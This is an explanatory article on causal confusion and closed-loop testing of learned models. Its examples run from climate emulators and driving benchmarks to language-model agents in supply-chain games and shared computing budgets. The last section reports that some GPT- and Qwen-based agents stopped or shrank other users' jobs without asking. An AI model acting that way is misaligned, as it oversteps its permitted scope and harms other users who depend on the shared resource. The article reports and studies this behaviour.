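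Heuer and colleagues then connected both versions to the global climate model ICON and started ten runs of 180 days with each. In further runs, they used the networks only in the tropics and kept the old formula elsewhere. The last column shows the rain rate that tropical cells exceeded only 0.01% of the time in the first two weeks of one tropics-only run.

| Network's inputs | Used everywhere | Used only in the tropics | Extreme rain (mm per hour) |
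|---|---|---|---|
| All | All runs failed after 6 to 18 hours | All runs reached 180 days | 1.34 |
| Without rain and snow | Runs lasted about 115 days on average, and two reached 180 | All runs reached 180 days | 13.07 |

The old formula gave 6.67 mm per hour and the detailed simulation 18.44, though the latter covered a smaller area in different years.

The reverse link is probably not the only reason for the crashes. The full network became unstable only when ICON also used it outside the tropics, in conditions unlike its training data, so unfamiliar inputs must have contributed. The lack of heavy rain in the tropics fits the reverse link more closely, since a network that produces convection only when rain is already present will produce too little of both. Even with two inputs removed, the network blurred the pattern of moisture over the tropics within a month, and when ICON used it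 everywhere, it produced negative amounts of water vapour near the poles.

Shapley values show which inputs a network uses, but not whether those inputs cause the output or result from it. Heuer and colleagues knew from physics that convection produces rain. They also saw no point in testing the networks on another recorded dataset, because rain would accompany convection there too.

### A brake light that predicts braking

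Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. A network that brakes whenever the light is on will match the recordings very well. On the road, however, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes. A network trained on pictures without the dashboard drives better, because it has to react to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

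To test this, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper) and playing three Atari games. For each task, they trained one network on ordinary observations and another on observations that also revealed the previous action, for example as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the networks made almost no errors on held-out recordings. When they had to act, the networks with the extra input either needed many more recordings to do as well or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra input had lower error on held-out recordings but scored lower in play.

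Real observations can contain such traces without anyone adding them. A car's recent positions reveal how the driver has just been steering and braking. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

| Inputs | Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
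| Current view and past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Current view only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot, but all three measures of actual driving favoured the network with the larger error on recordings.

The remedy of de Haan and colleagues starts with a single network that learns to work with any selection of inputs. During training, they hide a random selection each time and tell the network which inputs are missing:

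π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of inputs, G is a list of ones and zeros that keeps or hides each of them, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. Each G gives a separate policy. The recordings can't show which policy uses the true causes, so the next step, called targeted intervention, is to run the policies and record the total reward of each run. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible selections, so the method fits a linear regression of the reward on G and tries selections with higher predicted reward more often. The random selections of inputs serve as excitation.

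In MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the true causes, and after tens of runs its rewards came close to those of networks without the extra input. A rival method that also learns by acting needed about 1,500 runs to do as well in Hopper. If the expert is available, the builder can instead ask what the expert would do in the situations where the policies disagree most. In the same two tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about situations the learner gets into. Asking about disagreements failed in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is not quite the same as scoring well.

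The method needs inputs that separate causes from traces. A picture mixes both in the same pixels, so for the Atari games de Haan and colleagues first compressed each picture into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. When they deliberately mixed the three MountainCar inputs together, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions to the expert. The regression also assumes that each input adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward, which would be wrong if two inputs were useful only together. Some of the trial policies will ignore something essential, such as the pedestrian, so the builder of a real car would have to run them in a simulator.

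### Repeating the last action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) study the most common form of causal confusion, which they call the copycat problem. Suppose a driver in a 100-frame recording waits at a red light for the first 60 frames and then drives off. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets 98 of the last 99 frames right. If the policy controls the car, it starts by braking, keeps repeating that action, and never drives off.

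The problem arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the inputs reveal the previous action. Finer time steps could therefore make it worse. If a driver changes pedals once every 10 seconds, a policy that copies the previous action is wrong on one frame in 10 at one frame per second, but only one in 100 at ten frames per second. The most important mistakes happen when the driver reacts to something, and they make up a smaller share of the score as the frame rate rises.

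To test whether trained policies copy their earlier actions, Wen and colleagues gave imitator networks two consecutive observations of simulated robots. They then measured how well a separate small network could predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitators' actions were more predictable than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the predictor's average squared error was 0.69 on the expert's actions and 0.018 on the imitator's. Policies whose actions were much more predictable than the expert's also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. A builder can run the same check on any imitator if they have recordings of it in control.

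Hiding past observations is a crude remedy, because a single image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. Wen and colleagues train a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal signals, while the policy learns to make this hard. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs, since the next action is usually the same. So they also give the adversary the correct next action, which keeps training from pushing the policy to remove information the two actions share. They report significant improvements across their tasks, and training doesn't require the policy to act in the environment. But the builder has to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading input.

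Copying also distorts comparisons between self-driving systems. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) cites research in which a simple network that used the car's own speed and position beat much more elaborate designs on recorded data. A car's path over the next few seconds depends heavily on how it is already moving, so a planner can score well while making little use of information about other traffic.

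Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark from Waymo's traffic recordings that rewards copying less. It gives a planner the same first second of driving but several destinations, reached by going straight, turning or changing lanes. Each is as far from the start as the recorded car's destination. The planner then drives in a simulator, which checks whether it arrives, hits anything, leaves the road or accelerates too hard. A planner that merely continues its past motion can reach only some of the destinations. Zhou and colleagues report that adding reinforcement learning to an imitation-trained planner made it safer and more adaptable.

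However, the benchmark changes two things at once. At a junction where most recorded cars go straight, a left turn both departs from the past motion and is rare in the training data. A planner could fail at it because it copies the past motion or because it has seen too few left turns. A tester could separate these explanations by comparing common and rare turns that depart equally from the past motion.

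### Mistaking an action for evidence

A trace of the old policy can mislead a model even if the builder removes every indicator light, because the model's own past actions are also inputs. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. In the recordings, an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on them correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. But the model itself doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty:

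P(prize | opens box 1) = 1
P(prize | do(opens box 1)) = 1/2

The confounder is the prize's location, which the expert knew and the model doesn't. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error self-delusion.

When a model makes repeated choices, the error can compound. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model without this information starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and loses. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds double, and the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. Ten losses in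 a row on that machine would raise it above 99%. If the model leaves out the factor for its own choice, a single loss correctly lowers the probability to about 8%.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds with each method. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more machines at first, and by the end of each run it mostly chose the best one. Six runs only illustrate the point, but the calculation doesn't depend on them. More recordings would not help, because the model's estimates of what the expert does are already correct.

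The same argument applies to language models, which learn from text by people who had information the model lacks. Suppose a chatbot says, without having seen the menu, that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers. In its training data, statements like that usually came from people who had seen the menu. If the chatbot gives its own guess the same weight, it treats the guess as evidence that the restaurant serves cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's output to its later training data would confirm its errors in the same way. They expect the effect to be negligible when the rest of the conversation reveals the hidden facts, for example because the user has pasted in the menu. Their cheeseburger dialogue is imaginary, and the paper doesn't measure how often real chatbots make this mistake.

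Ortega and colleagues propose training the model to avoid this error by letting it choose its own action first. A teacher who knows the hidden fact then reveals what the expert would have done, and the training penalizes the model for giving that action a low probability. The model's own choice stays in its history, so it learns how little such choices reveal about the hidden fact. This method requires a teacher during training. Recordings alone are generally not enough, because they don't show what would have happened after the model opened a different box from the expert. A simpler option is to record what the expert saw. If the inputs show where the prize is, observing an action and choosing it lead to the same prediction, and the error disappears.

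### Causes that rose together

A model can learn the wrong effects for two real causes if they always changed together in its training data. The Ai2 Climate Emulator, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is a network trained to reproduce the output of a physics-based climate model. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes how two earlier versions failed. One had learned from simulations of 1940 to 2020, in which the sea warmed as carbon dioxide rose. The other had learned from climates that had settled at one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide, so higher carbon dioxide always came with a warmer sea.

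Both versions worked well when sea temperature and carbon dioxide matched. But when researchers warmed the sea by 4 degrees and left carbon dioxide alone, the land cooled in the first version. When they suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the air in the second version jumped almost immediately to the state it would have after the sea had finished warming.

A linear example shows how warming the sea can appear to cool the land. Let s be the warming of the sea and c a measure of carbon dioxide, scaled so that s = c in all the training data, and suppose the land warms by 1.5c. These three models then have exactly the same error on the data:

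land = 1.5s
land = 1.5c
land = 2.5c − s

If the sea warms by 4 degrees while c stays at zero, they predict land temperature changes of 6, 0 and −4 degrees. Training can lead to a model that makes any of these predictions, however much data of this kind there is.

Clark and colleagues broke the link between carbon dioxide and sea temperature by running new simulations with the physics-based model. In nine simulations of five years each, the sea warmed by 1 degree a year. Every 30 days, they redrew the carbon dioxide level at random, between a quarter of a central value and four times that value. The central value was one, two or four times the recent level, with three simulations for each. They chose 30 days mainly to give the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, time to adjust to each new level.

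The new emulator was trained on equal parts historical simulations, simulations of settled climates, and simulations with random carbon dioxide levels. When Clark and colleagues raised sea temperatures by 4 degrees, the emulator's pattern of air temperature changes typically differed from the physics-based model's by 0.22 degrees, averaged over the globe. In another test, sea temperatures followed the historical record but carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level. The older version, trained on historical simulations, predicted too little air warming between 1980 and 2020, about 0.3 degrees, while the new one closely matched the physics-based model.

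The sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide is a harder test because parts of the atmosphere respond at different speeds. In the physics-based model, the stratosphere cools over about 60 days, while the lower air warms gradually with the sea. The older version of the emulator, designed for settled climates, completed the change in less than 15 days in the stratosphere and about 90 days in the lower air. It also predicted an initial drop in rainfall of almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times too much. The new emulator matched the physics-based model's speed at all levels of the atmosphere and reached the right final state in a ten-year run.

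The new emulator also had a different design from the older ones, so Clark and colleagues trained other versions to find out what had made the difference. They left out the simulations with random carbon dioxide, left out a rule that forces the emulator to conserve energy, or did both. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points, and always used 90 simulated years so that the versions without random carbon dioxide had as much data as the others.

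Without the random simulations, the emulator did reasonably well when carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level but not in the harder tests. Ten years after the sudden quadrupling, it had still not reached the right climate. The energy rule slowed the false jump but did not remove it. Once the training data included random carbon dioxide levels, the emulator roughly conserved energy even without the rule. Like the constraints on cooling models described earlier, the rule excludes some wrong answers without determining the right one. It corrects the temperature by the same amount everywhere, so the heat may still go to the wrong places.

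However, the new emulator was less accurate near sea ice, which varied little in its training data. In one of four 1,000-year runs, the stratosphere suddenly lost almost all its water in year 506, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 degrees in about eight years. The random simulations don't seem to have caused this.

This approach requires a simulator because nobody can set the real atmosphere's carbon dioxide to a new value every month. The emulator then inherits the simulator's errors. Clark and colleagues changed only two variables, but methane, aerosols and other influences can also vary separately. People who model markets or hospitals often lack a simulator they trust this much, so they have to vary the real system instead.

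### When using every input predicts better

These cases seem to suggest that a builder should use only causes as inputs. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested a version of this advice on 16 prediction tasks about health, work, education, social benefits and voting. In each task, they trained models on one group of people or places and tested them on another. They used published research to label inputs as causal or, by a looser standard, "arguably causal". For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking among the causes and high blood pressure as an effect.

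Models given every available input were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within statistical uncertainty, in both the original and new groups. Their accuracy fell no more in the new group than that of models given fewer inputs. Adding effects of the target to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new group in all five tasks that had such effects. Algorithms designed to find stable causal relations did no better than ordinary models given the arguably causal inputs.

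The comparison is partly between many inputs and few. For example, Nastl and Hardt had 7,491 inputs for predicting deaths in hospital and labelled five of them as causal. In seven of the tasks, the models with causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome every time. The result is still relevant in practice, because a builder who keeps only the certain causes will often be left with very few inputs.

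In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined the three tasks in which causal inputs had fallen furthest behind. Many of the inputs labelled causal, such as place of birth in predicting income, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between groups, while the relation hardly changed for many other inputs. Machlanski and colleagues suspect that some inputs were mislabelled or that some confounders were not recorded. Nastl and Hardt offer another explanation, that real causal effects often differ between places. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching much more in Tennessee than in California. Under either explanation, an input labelled causal may not have a stable relation to the outcome.

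Machlanski and colleagues also give an artificial example in which the causal inputs win. In simplified form, it is

y = x + s·r + noise

where x is the "causal" input, r is another input, and s is 1 during training. If all the variables are independent with a variance of 1, the average squared errors are as follows.

| s in use | Model with x only | Model with x and r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
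| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

The second input remains worth using until it has lost half its effect. This fits the theory: a model using all the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error if someone may change the inputs by any amount, but other models can do better when the changes are mild. However, if we read the example as a structural equation, r is also a cause of y, and its effect changes. The example therefore shows the value of stable inputs more than that of causal ones.

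Choosing the right inputs can help even when nothing changes between training and use. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) studied the Markov boundary, the smallest set of inputs that makes all the others redundant for predicting the target. Under standard assumptions, it consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In 3,450 artificial tasks with 1,000 records each, knowing the true set reduced the typical error by 35% for ridge regression, 12% for TabPFN (a large network pre-trained on artificial tables), and 2% for LASSO (a regression that drops weak inputs automatically).

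Finding that set from the data was much less successful. One of the three search algorithms finished none of the tasks with 100 inputs, and the other two finished none with more than 200, where the true set helps most. With 200 inputs, the most reliable algorithm's selection improved ridge regression in 98.9% of tasks but TabPFN in only 37.4%. Wan and colleagues explain that an unnecessary input adds an error that shrinks as the data grow, while leaving out a needed one causes an error that never disappears. If prediction is the only aim, keeping too many inputs is therefore usually safer than keeping too few.

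### Inputs for choosing an action

In none of these comparisons could a model's output change its inputs. In the tests by Nastl and Hardt, diabetes can raise blood pressure in every group of people, and predicting diabetes doesn't change anyone's blood pressure. An effect of the target, such as blood pressure, can then be a good input. The convection network's output, however, could change its inputs because the network replaced the process that produced the rain.

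A forecast can also fail because somebody else acts on an input. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) notes that a model that diagnoses disease from symptoms implicitly assumes that nobody will intervene on those symptoms. If a model uses fever to detect infections and the hospital starts giving every new patient a fever-reducing drug, the model will miss infections it used to find. A model that uses all the direct causes of infection, and nothing else, stays valid whichever inputs somebody changes, but hospitals rarely record all of those causes.

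Whether to include an input when estimating an action's effect also depends on when the input was measured. Suppose a drug affects stroke risk only by lowering blood pressure. If it lowers blood pressure by 10 points, and each point adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, the drug reduces the risk by 2 percentage points. A regression that includes blood pressure measured after treatment can estimate the drug's effect as zero, because the drug makes no further difference among patients with the same later reading. Blood pressure measured before treatment should be included if doctors used it to decide who got the drug, because it is then a confounder.

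The later reading will often predict strokes better, so a builder who chooses inputs by held-out error might well pick the wrong one. If the hospital's records keep only one reading per patient per year, the builder may not be able to tell whether that reading came before or after the treatment.

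## Testing with the loop closed before release

Good inputs make a model less likely to fail in use, but recorded data can't show how it will behave once it is in control. An offline test scores a model on records that its outputs cannot change. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the model's outputs change its later inputs. Closed-loop tests cost more and give noisier results, but they can reveal errors that build up over many steps and errors that appear only when several models act on the same system.

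### How small errors compound

Suppose a model steers a car and makes ten decisions a second. Each decision pushes the car 1 centimetre further to the left. Let e be the car's distance from the middle of the lane, and g the share of that distance that carries over to the next step:

e(t+1) = g · e(t) + 1

The value of g is below 1 if the model steers back towards the middle, and above 1 if an off-centre view causes a small steering error that takes it further away.

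| Steps | g = 0.95 | g = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 10 | 8 cm | 13 cm |
| 50 | 18 cm | 2.1 m |
| 100 | 20 cm | 26 m |

With g = 0.95, the car never strays more than 20 centimetres, but with g = 1.05 it leaves its lane within five seconds. An offline test puts the car back on the recorded path before every decision, so e(t) is always zero and the measured error is 1 centimetre whatever the value of g. Even a closed-loop test would barely separate the two models if it ran for only ten steps.

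*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving systems, describes how g can rise above 1. A model that imitates an expert driver strays slightly from the expert's path and meets situations that are rare in the recordings. It makes larger errors there and strays further. One remedy is to add artificially disturbed situations to the training data so that the model learns to recover.

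Errors can also grow by crossing a threshold. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe a system that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds, it loses perhaps 2% of its progress score. On a longer route, it misses a green light, waits through the red, falls behind schedule and runs out of time. They call this the snowball effect and offer it as a possible explanation for some closed-loop failures, but they did not measure it.

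### Offline and closed-loop scores in driving

Wang and colleagues collected published scores to see whether offline tests predict closed-loop driving. Their closed-loop scores come from Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in the simulator CARLA, where other vehicles react to the car. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

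The traditional offline measure is displacement error, the distance between the path a model plans and the path the recorded driver took.

| Method | Displacement error | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 |

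The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.14. (The paper prints −0.36, which does not match its table.) If displacement error were a good guide, the correlation would be close to −1, because smaller errors would go with higher scores. Removing TCP changes the correlation to +0.37. Seven methods are too few to show that the two measures are unrelated in general, but choosing the one with the smallest error would have meant choosing UniAD, which had the second-lowest driving score.

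A newer offline benchmark, NAVSIM, does much better. It takes a model's plan for the next four seconds and checks it against the recorded traffic:

score = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays in the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps a safe time to collision, C how comfortable the ride is, and EP how much progress it makes along the route. Because NC and DAC multiply the other terms, a plan that causes a collision scores zero however smooth it is. The rank correlation between this score and the closed-loop driving score was 0.90 across eight methods.

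Three of the 28 pairs of methods were still in the wrong order. SafeDrive came third offline but fifth in the closed loop, behind Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. DriveSuprim came first offline but second to SparseDriveV2 in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to excessive caution, which they say the closed-loop benchmark penalizes. Their data don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress in the offline test than Hydra-NeXt or VADv2, and the version of Bench2Drive used for this comparison reports slow driving separately instead of subtracting it from the driving score.

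Chance is a simpler explanation for the three reversed pairs, which differ by 6, 7 and 9 points. Wang and colleagues note that a single model's driving score varies by about 5 points from run to run, and most published scores come from one run. If 5 points is the standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points.

The eight methods also differ in their cameras, networks and training data. Wang and colleagues cite research by the driverless-car company Waymo in which closed-loop failures fell predictably as offline error fell within one family of models, but not between families. An offline score may therefore be a better guide for comparing versions of one design than for choosing between designs. A high rank correlation also doesn't show that any of the methods is good enough to release. The best of the eight succeeded on 70% of routes.

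### Errors in the closed-loop benchmark

A closed-loop test can itself be faulty. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's software sometimes drives the car in place of the model. Most of the tested models output a path, which a separate controller turns into steering. Bench2Drive's default controller also receives the next target point on the route. Whenever steering towards that point requires a smaller angle than following the model's path, or the car is far off course, the controller steers towards the point instead of following the path. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames.

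Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned off this override and reran two models on a standard subset of ten routes. They then also corrected the target points, which were much further ahead in the benchmark than in the training data. For UniAD, the typical distance was 65 metres in the test and 5 metres in training.

| Driver | Default benchmark | Without override | Without override, corrected target points |
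|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – | – |

The two models' default scores are almost equal, but most of UniAD's score came from the controller. The last row shows a dummy that drives towards the target point at 5 metres per second and ignores everything in its way. It scored within 5 points of both models, so the default test on these routes hardly measured perception.

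Ten routes are a small sample, and the effect looks smaller on all 220. After both corrections, UniAD's score on the full set fell from the published 45.81 to 37.58, while VAD's rose from 42.35 to 46.18, putting VAD ahead. The corrections do not change the rank correlation of 0.90 in the earlier comparison, because UniAD was already the lowest of the eight methods. However, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested only one of the other seven.

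Bench2Drive's comfort score had a different fault. It counts the one-second pieces of a drive in which acceleration, turning and jerk stay within limits, so a stationary car passes every time. The software also miscalculated some of these quantities, for instance by treating 20 readings a second as 10, so moving cars almost always failed. Across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time the car spent standing still, so tuning a model to the score would have rewarded it for getting stuck. After Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the calculations and scored comfort per stretch of road, the correlation was 0.06.

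### An offline check for instability

Climate modellers have a similar problem with networks that estimate convection. Like the networks of Heuer and colleagues described earlier, these can score well offline and still crash the climate model. A full run takes a lot of computing, so Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, looked for a way to predict crashes with less.

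A network can be stable alone but unstable in combination with the air around it. Let q be extra humidity, w upward wind and time be in days:

rate of change of q = −0.5·q + w
rate of change of w = q − 0.5·w

If the wind stays at zero, the extra humidity shrinks by 39% a day. But when water vapor condenses, it warms the air, which rises and brings up more humidity. If q and w start out equal, both grow by 65% a day, or 33-fold in a week. An offline test of the first equation would not reveal this growth.

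The check of Brenowitz and colleagues does the same calculation for a whole column of air:

1. Start from a typical state of the atmosphere and calculate how much each of the network's outputs changes when each input changes slightly. This gives a matrix.
2. Combine the matrix with simplified equations for gravity waves, which arise when buoyancy pulls displaced air back towards its old level.
3. For each wavelength, calculate the eigenvalues λ of the combined matrix. Each one belongs to a pattern, called a mode, that changes over time as e^(λt). The real part of λ is the growth rate, and the imaginary part gives the speed at which the pattern travels.
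4. Look for modes that grow and also travel faster than 5 metres per second.

They first applied it to a network that had crashed a climate model after six days. Earlier work had stabilized the network by removing its inputs from the upper atmosphere, where humidity is largely an effect of convection.

| Upper-air inputs | Highest speed of a growing mode | Full climate run |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
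| Humidity only | 50 m/s | Not run |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | Not run |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because both outcomes were known in advance and nobody ran the other two versions. Every version, including the stable one, had some growing modes that stood still or moved slowly. Growth alone is therefore not a sign of a coming crash, and the result depends on the speed limit of 5 metres per second.

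Another pair of networks, trained on a different simulation, provided a harder test. One ran for years in a climate model, and the other always crashed within about two weeks. At first the check gave a false alarm for the stable network, which appeared to have growing modes travelling faster than 300 metres per second, because both networks reacted very unevenly to tiny changes in their inputs. Brenowitz and colleagues then averaged the matrix over many slightly altered inputs, and the check separated the two networks correctly.

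They also used the check to predict that adding random noise to the unstable network's inputs and averaging its outputs would suppress the fast-growing modes, with a sharp drop at about 16% noise. In full climate runs, the model always crashed within 21 days with up to 15% noise, but could run longer with 20%. There were only four runs at each noise level, but this is the best evidence for the check because the runs came after the prediction.

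Brenowitz and colleagues claim only "some skill" for the method. Its equations leave out the Earth's rotation and hold only for small disturbances, but the crash probably happens after the network has left the range of its training data. The check takes little compute and is useful for rejecting networks, but a network that passes still needs a full run.

Later work has added a check that needs only the network's design. Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander (2024), in *On the importance of learning non-local dynamics for stable data-driven climate modeling*, used a simple model of the winds high above the equator, which reverse direction about every 14 months. They trained 180 convolutional networks to estimate the drag that waves exert on these winds, and all of them explained about 99% of the variance in recorded data. In the closed loop, the winds reversed at realistic intervals only if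 each network output could draw on the whole column of air. A network whose outputs drew on about half the column failed, while one with as many parameters whose outputs drew on the full column kept the right timing for 1,000 simulated years. Networks with almost the same offline error could succeed or fail in the closed loop.

This is because the waves travel upwards, so the drag at the top depends on the winds far below. A larger network limited to the same narrow part of the column made the same kind of errors. But using the whole column as input does not always prevent failure. Some of the networks that Brenowitz and colleagues tested crashed even though every output could draw on every level.

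Stability also depends on how much of the system the test includes. In *climt-paraformer*, Wang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) report that a learned convection formula stayed stable for ten simulated years in a single column of air, which has no neighbouring columns to exchange waves with. Brenowitz and colleagues note that networks that work well in a single column can still crash a three-dimensional model. Even in the single-column test by Wang, Yadav and colleagues, rainfall in the coupled run differed noticeably from the offline results.

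### Language-model agents in the Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s about delays in supply chains. Each week, players acting as a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor decide how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain, and a player acting as the factory decides how much to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Orders take time to arrive, and shipments typically take another two weeks. The players try to keep the chain's total cost low, which includes a charge for holding beer in stock and a penalty for orders they can't fill. They usually produce a bullwhip effect, in which a small change in customer demand leads to larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain.

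Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the four players with language models and compared the results with games played under the same conditions by more than 100 Georgia Tech students. The best set-up used Qwen-3 4B, a small model, with a spending limit and a shared report of current customer demand. Its average costs were up to 80% lower than the student teams'. Without the limit and the report, the same model's costs were 77% lower than the students'. An older model, GPT-4o mini, had costs roughly double the students'.

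Results differed widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Long and colleagues played each 25-week game 30 times with the same customer demand and instructions.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

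Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for the spread of this variation through the chain. In the runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in any week were nearly the same from run to run, but the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. The differences also grew over the weeks, because an unusual order changes the stock and backlog that later decisions depend on.

Ordinary bullwhip studies ask how orders respond to changing demand. To separate this from the agents' own inconsistency, Long and colleagues split the variance of an order q, given customer demand D, into two parts:

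Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first part comes from demand and the second from the agents. With customer demand fixed at four units every week, the first part was zero, but orders still varied from run to run, and again varied more further up the chain. Smoother demand would therefore not solve the problem.

Asking the model for each order 10 or even 100 times and using the most common answer left the runs about as varied as before. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a sound ordering rule, overreact to backlogs and fail to account for beer that is already on its way. These flaws can't fully explain the variation, because a bad rule applied consistently would produce the same game every time. Some randomness must remain in the most common answer, perhaps because several orders are almost equally likely, and the delays then amplify it.

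Spending limits worked better. A cap tied to total customer demand reduced Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22%, its highest cost by 45% and its relative variation from 26% to 12%. Across models and set-ups, average cost fell by 3% to 41%. A limit prevents the agent from placing panic orders but doesn't improve its judgment, and a limit that is too tight would also stop it from responding to a real rise in demand.

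Further training gave the lowest costs. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play batches of games with artificial demand. They trained it to make orders more likely if they led to lower costs than the same player's orders in other games of the batch. They trained one model on the experience of all four positions, then used a copy of it for each firm. When they instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

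They present this as a contrast between system-wide and local goals. But the version of shared training used for the main results also scored each order by the later costs of the firm that placed it. The benefit therefore seems to come more from pooling the four firms' experience in one model than from giving them a common goal. Either way, the firms would have to share their data, which competing companies might refuse to do.

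### Harm that appears only in groups

Each agent in the Beer Game has its own position in the supply chain. When many agents use the same resource instead, a test with one agent can miss the effect of their combined actions. Suppose a main road always takes 20 minutes and a side road takes 10 + 0.1n minutes, where n is the number of cars on it. A navigation app tested on one car would correctly estimate that the side road saves almost 10 minutes. But if the app sends 100 cars down the side road, they save no time, and if it sends 200, each loses 10 minutes.

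Identical agents are especially likely to crowd together, because they react to the same evidence in the same way. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), language-model agents chose between two options after seeing a shared record of an earlier success. In all 24 runs, every agent chose the same option. The paper also tests a simple way to break this symmetry by giving each agent a private random number and sending those with low numbers to the other option.

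*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each have an agent that runs computing jobs overnight, and the shared budget is too small for all the jobs. The agents have to work out from their users' messages which jobs matter most. The table shows the value of the completed jobs as a share of the value the best possible plan would achieve.

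| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

The gap has several causes. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 members. Other agents spent the budget on jobs that never finished. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, but Opus 5 agents never did. Adding an agent with no jobs of its own, told to direct the others and rank jobs by value, raised the Claude teams' scores above the single agent's in groups of 4 and 8.

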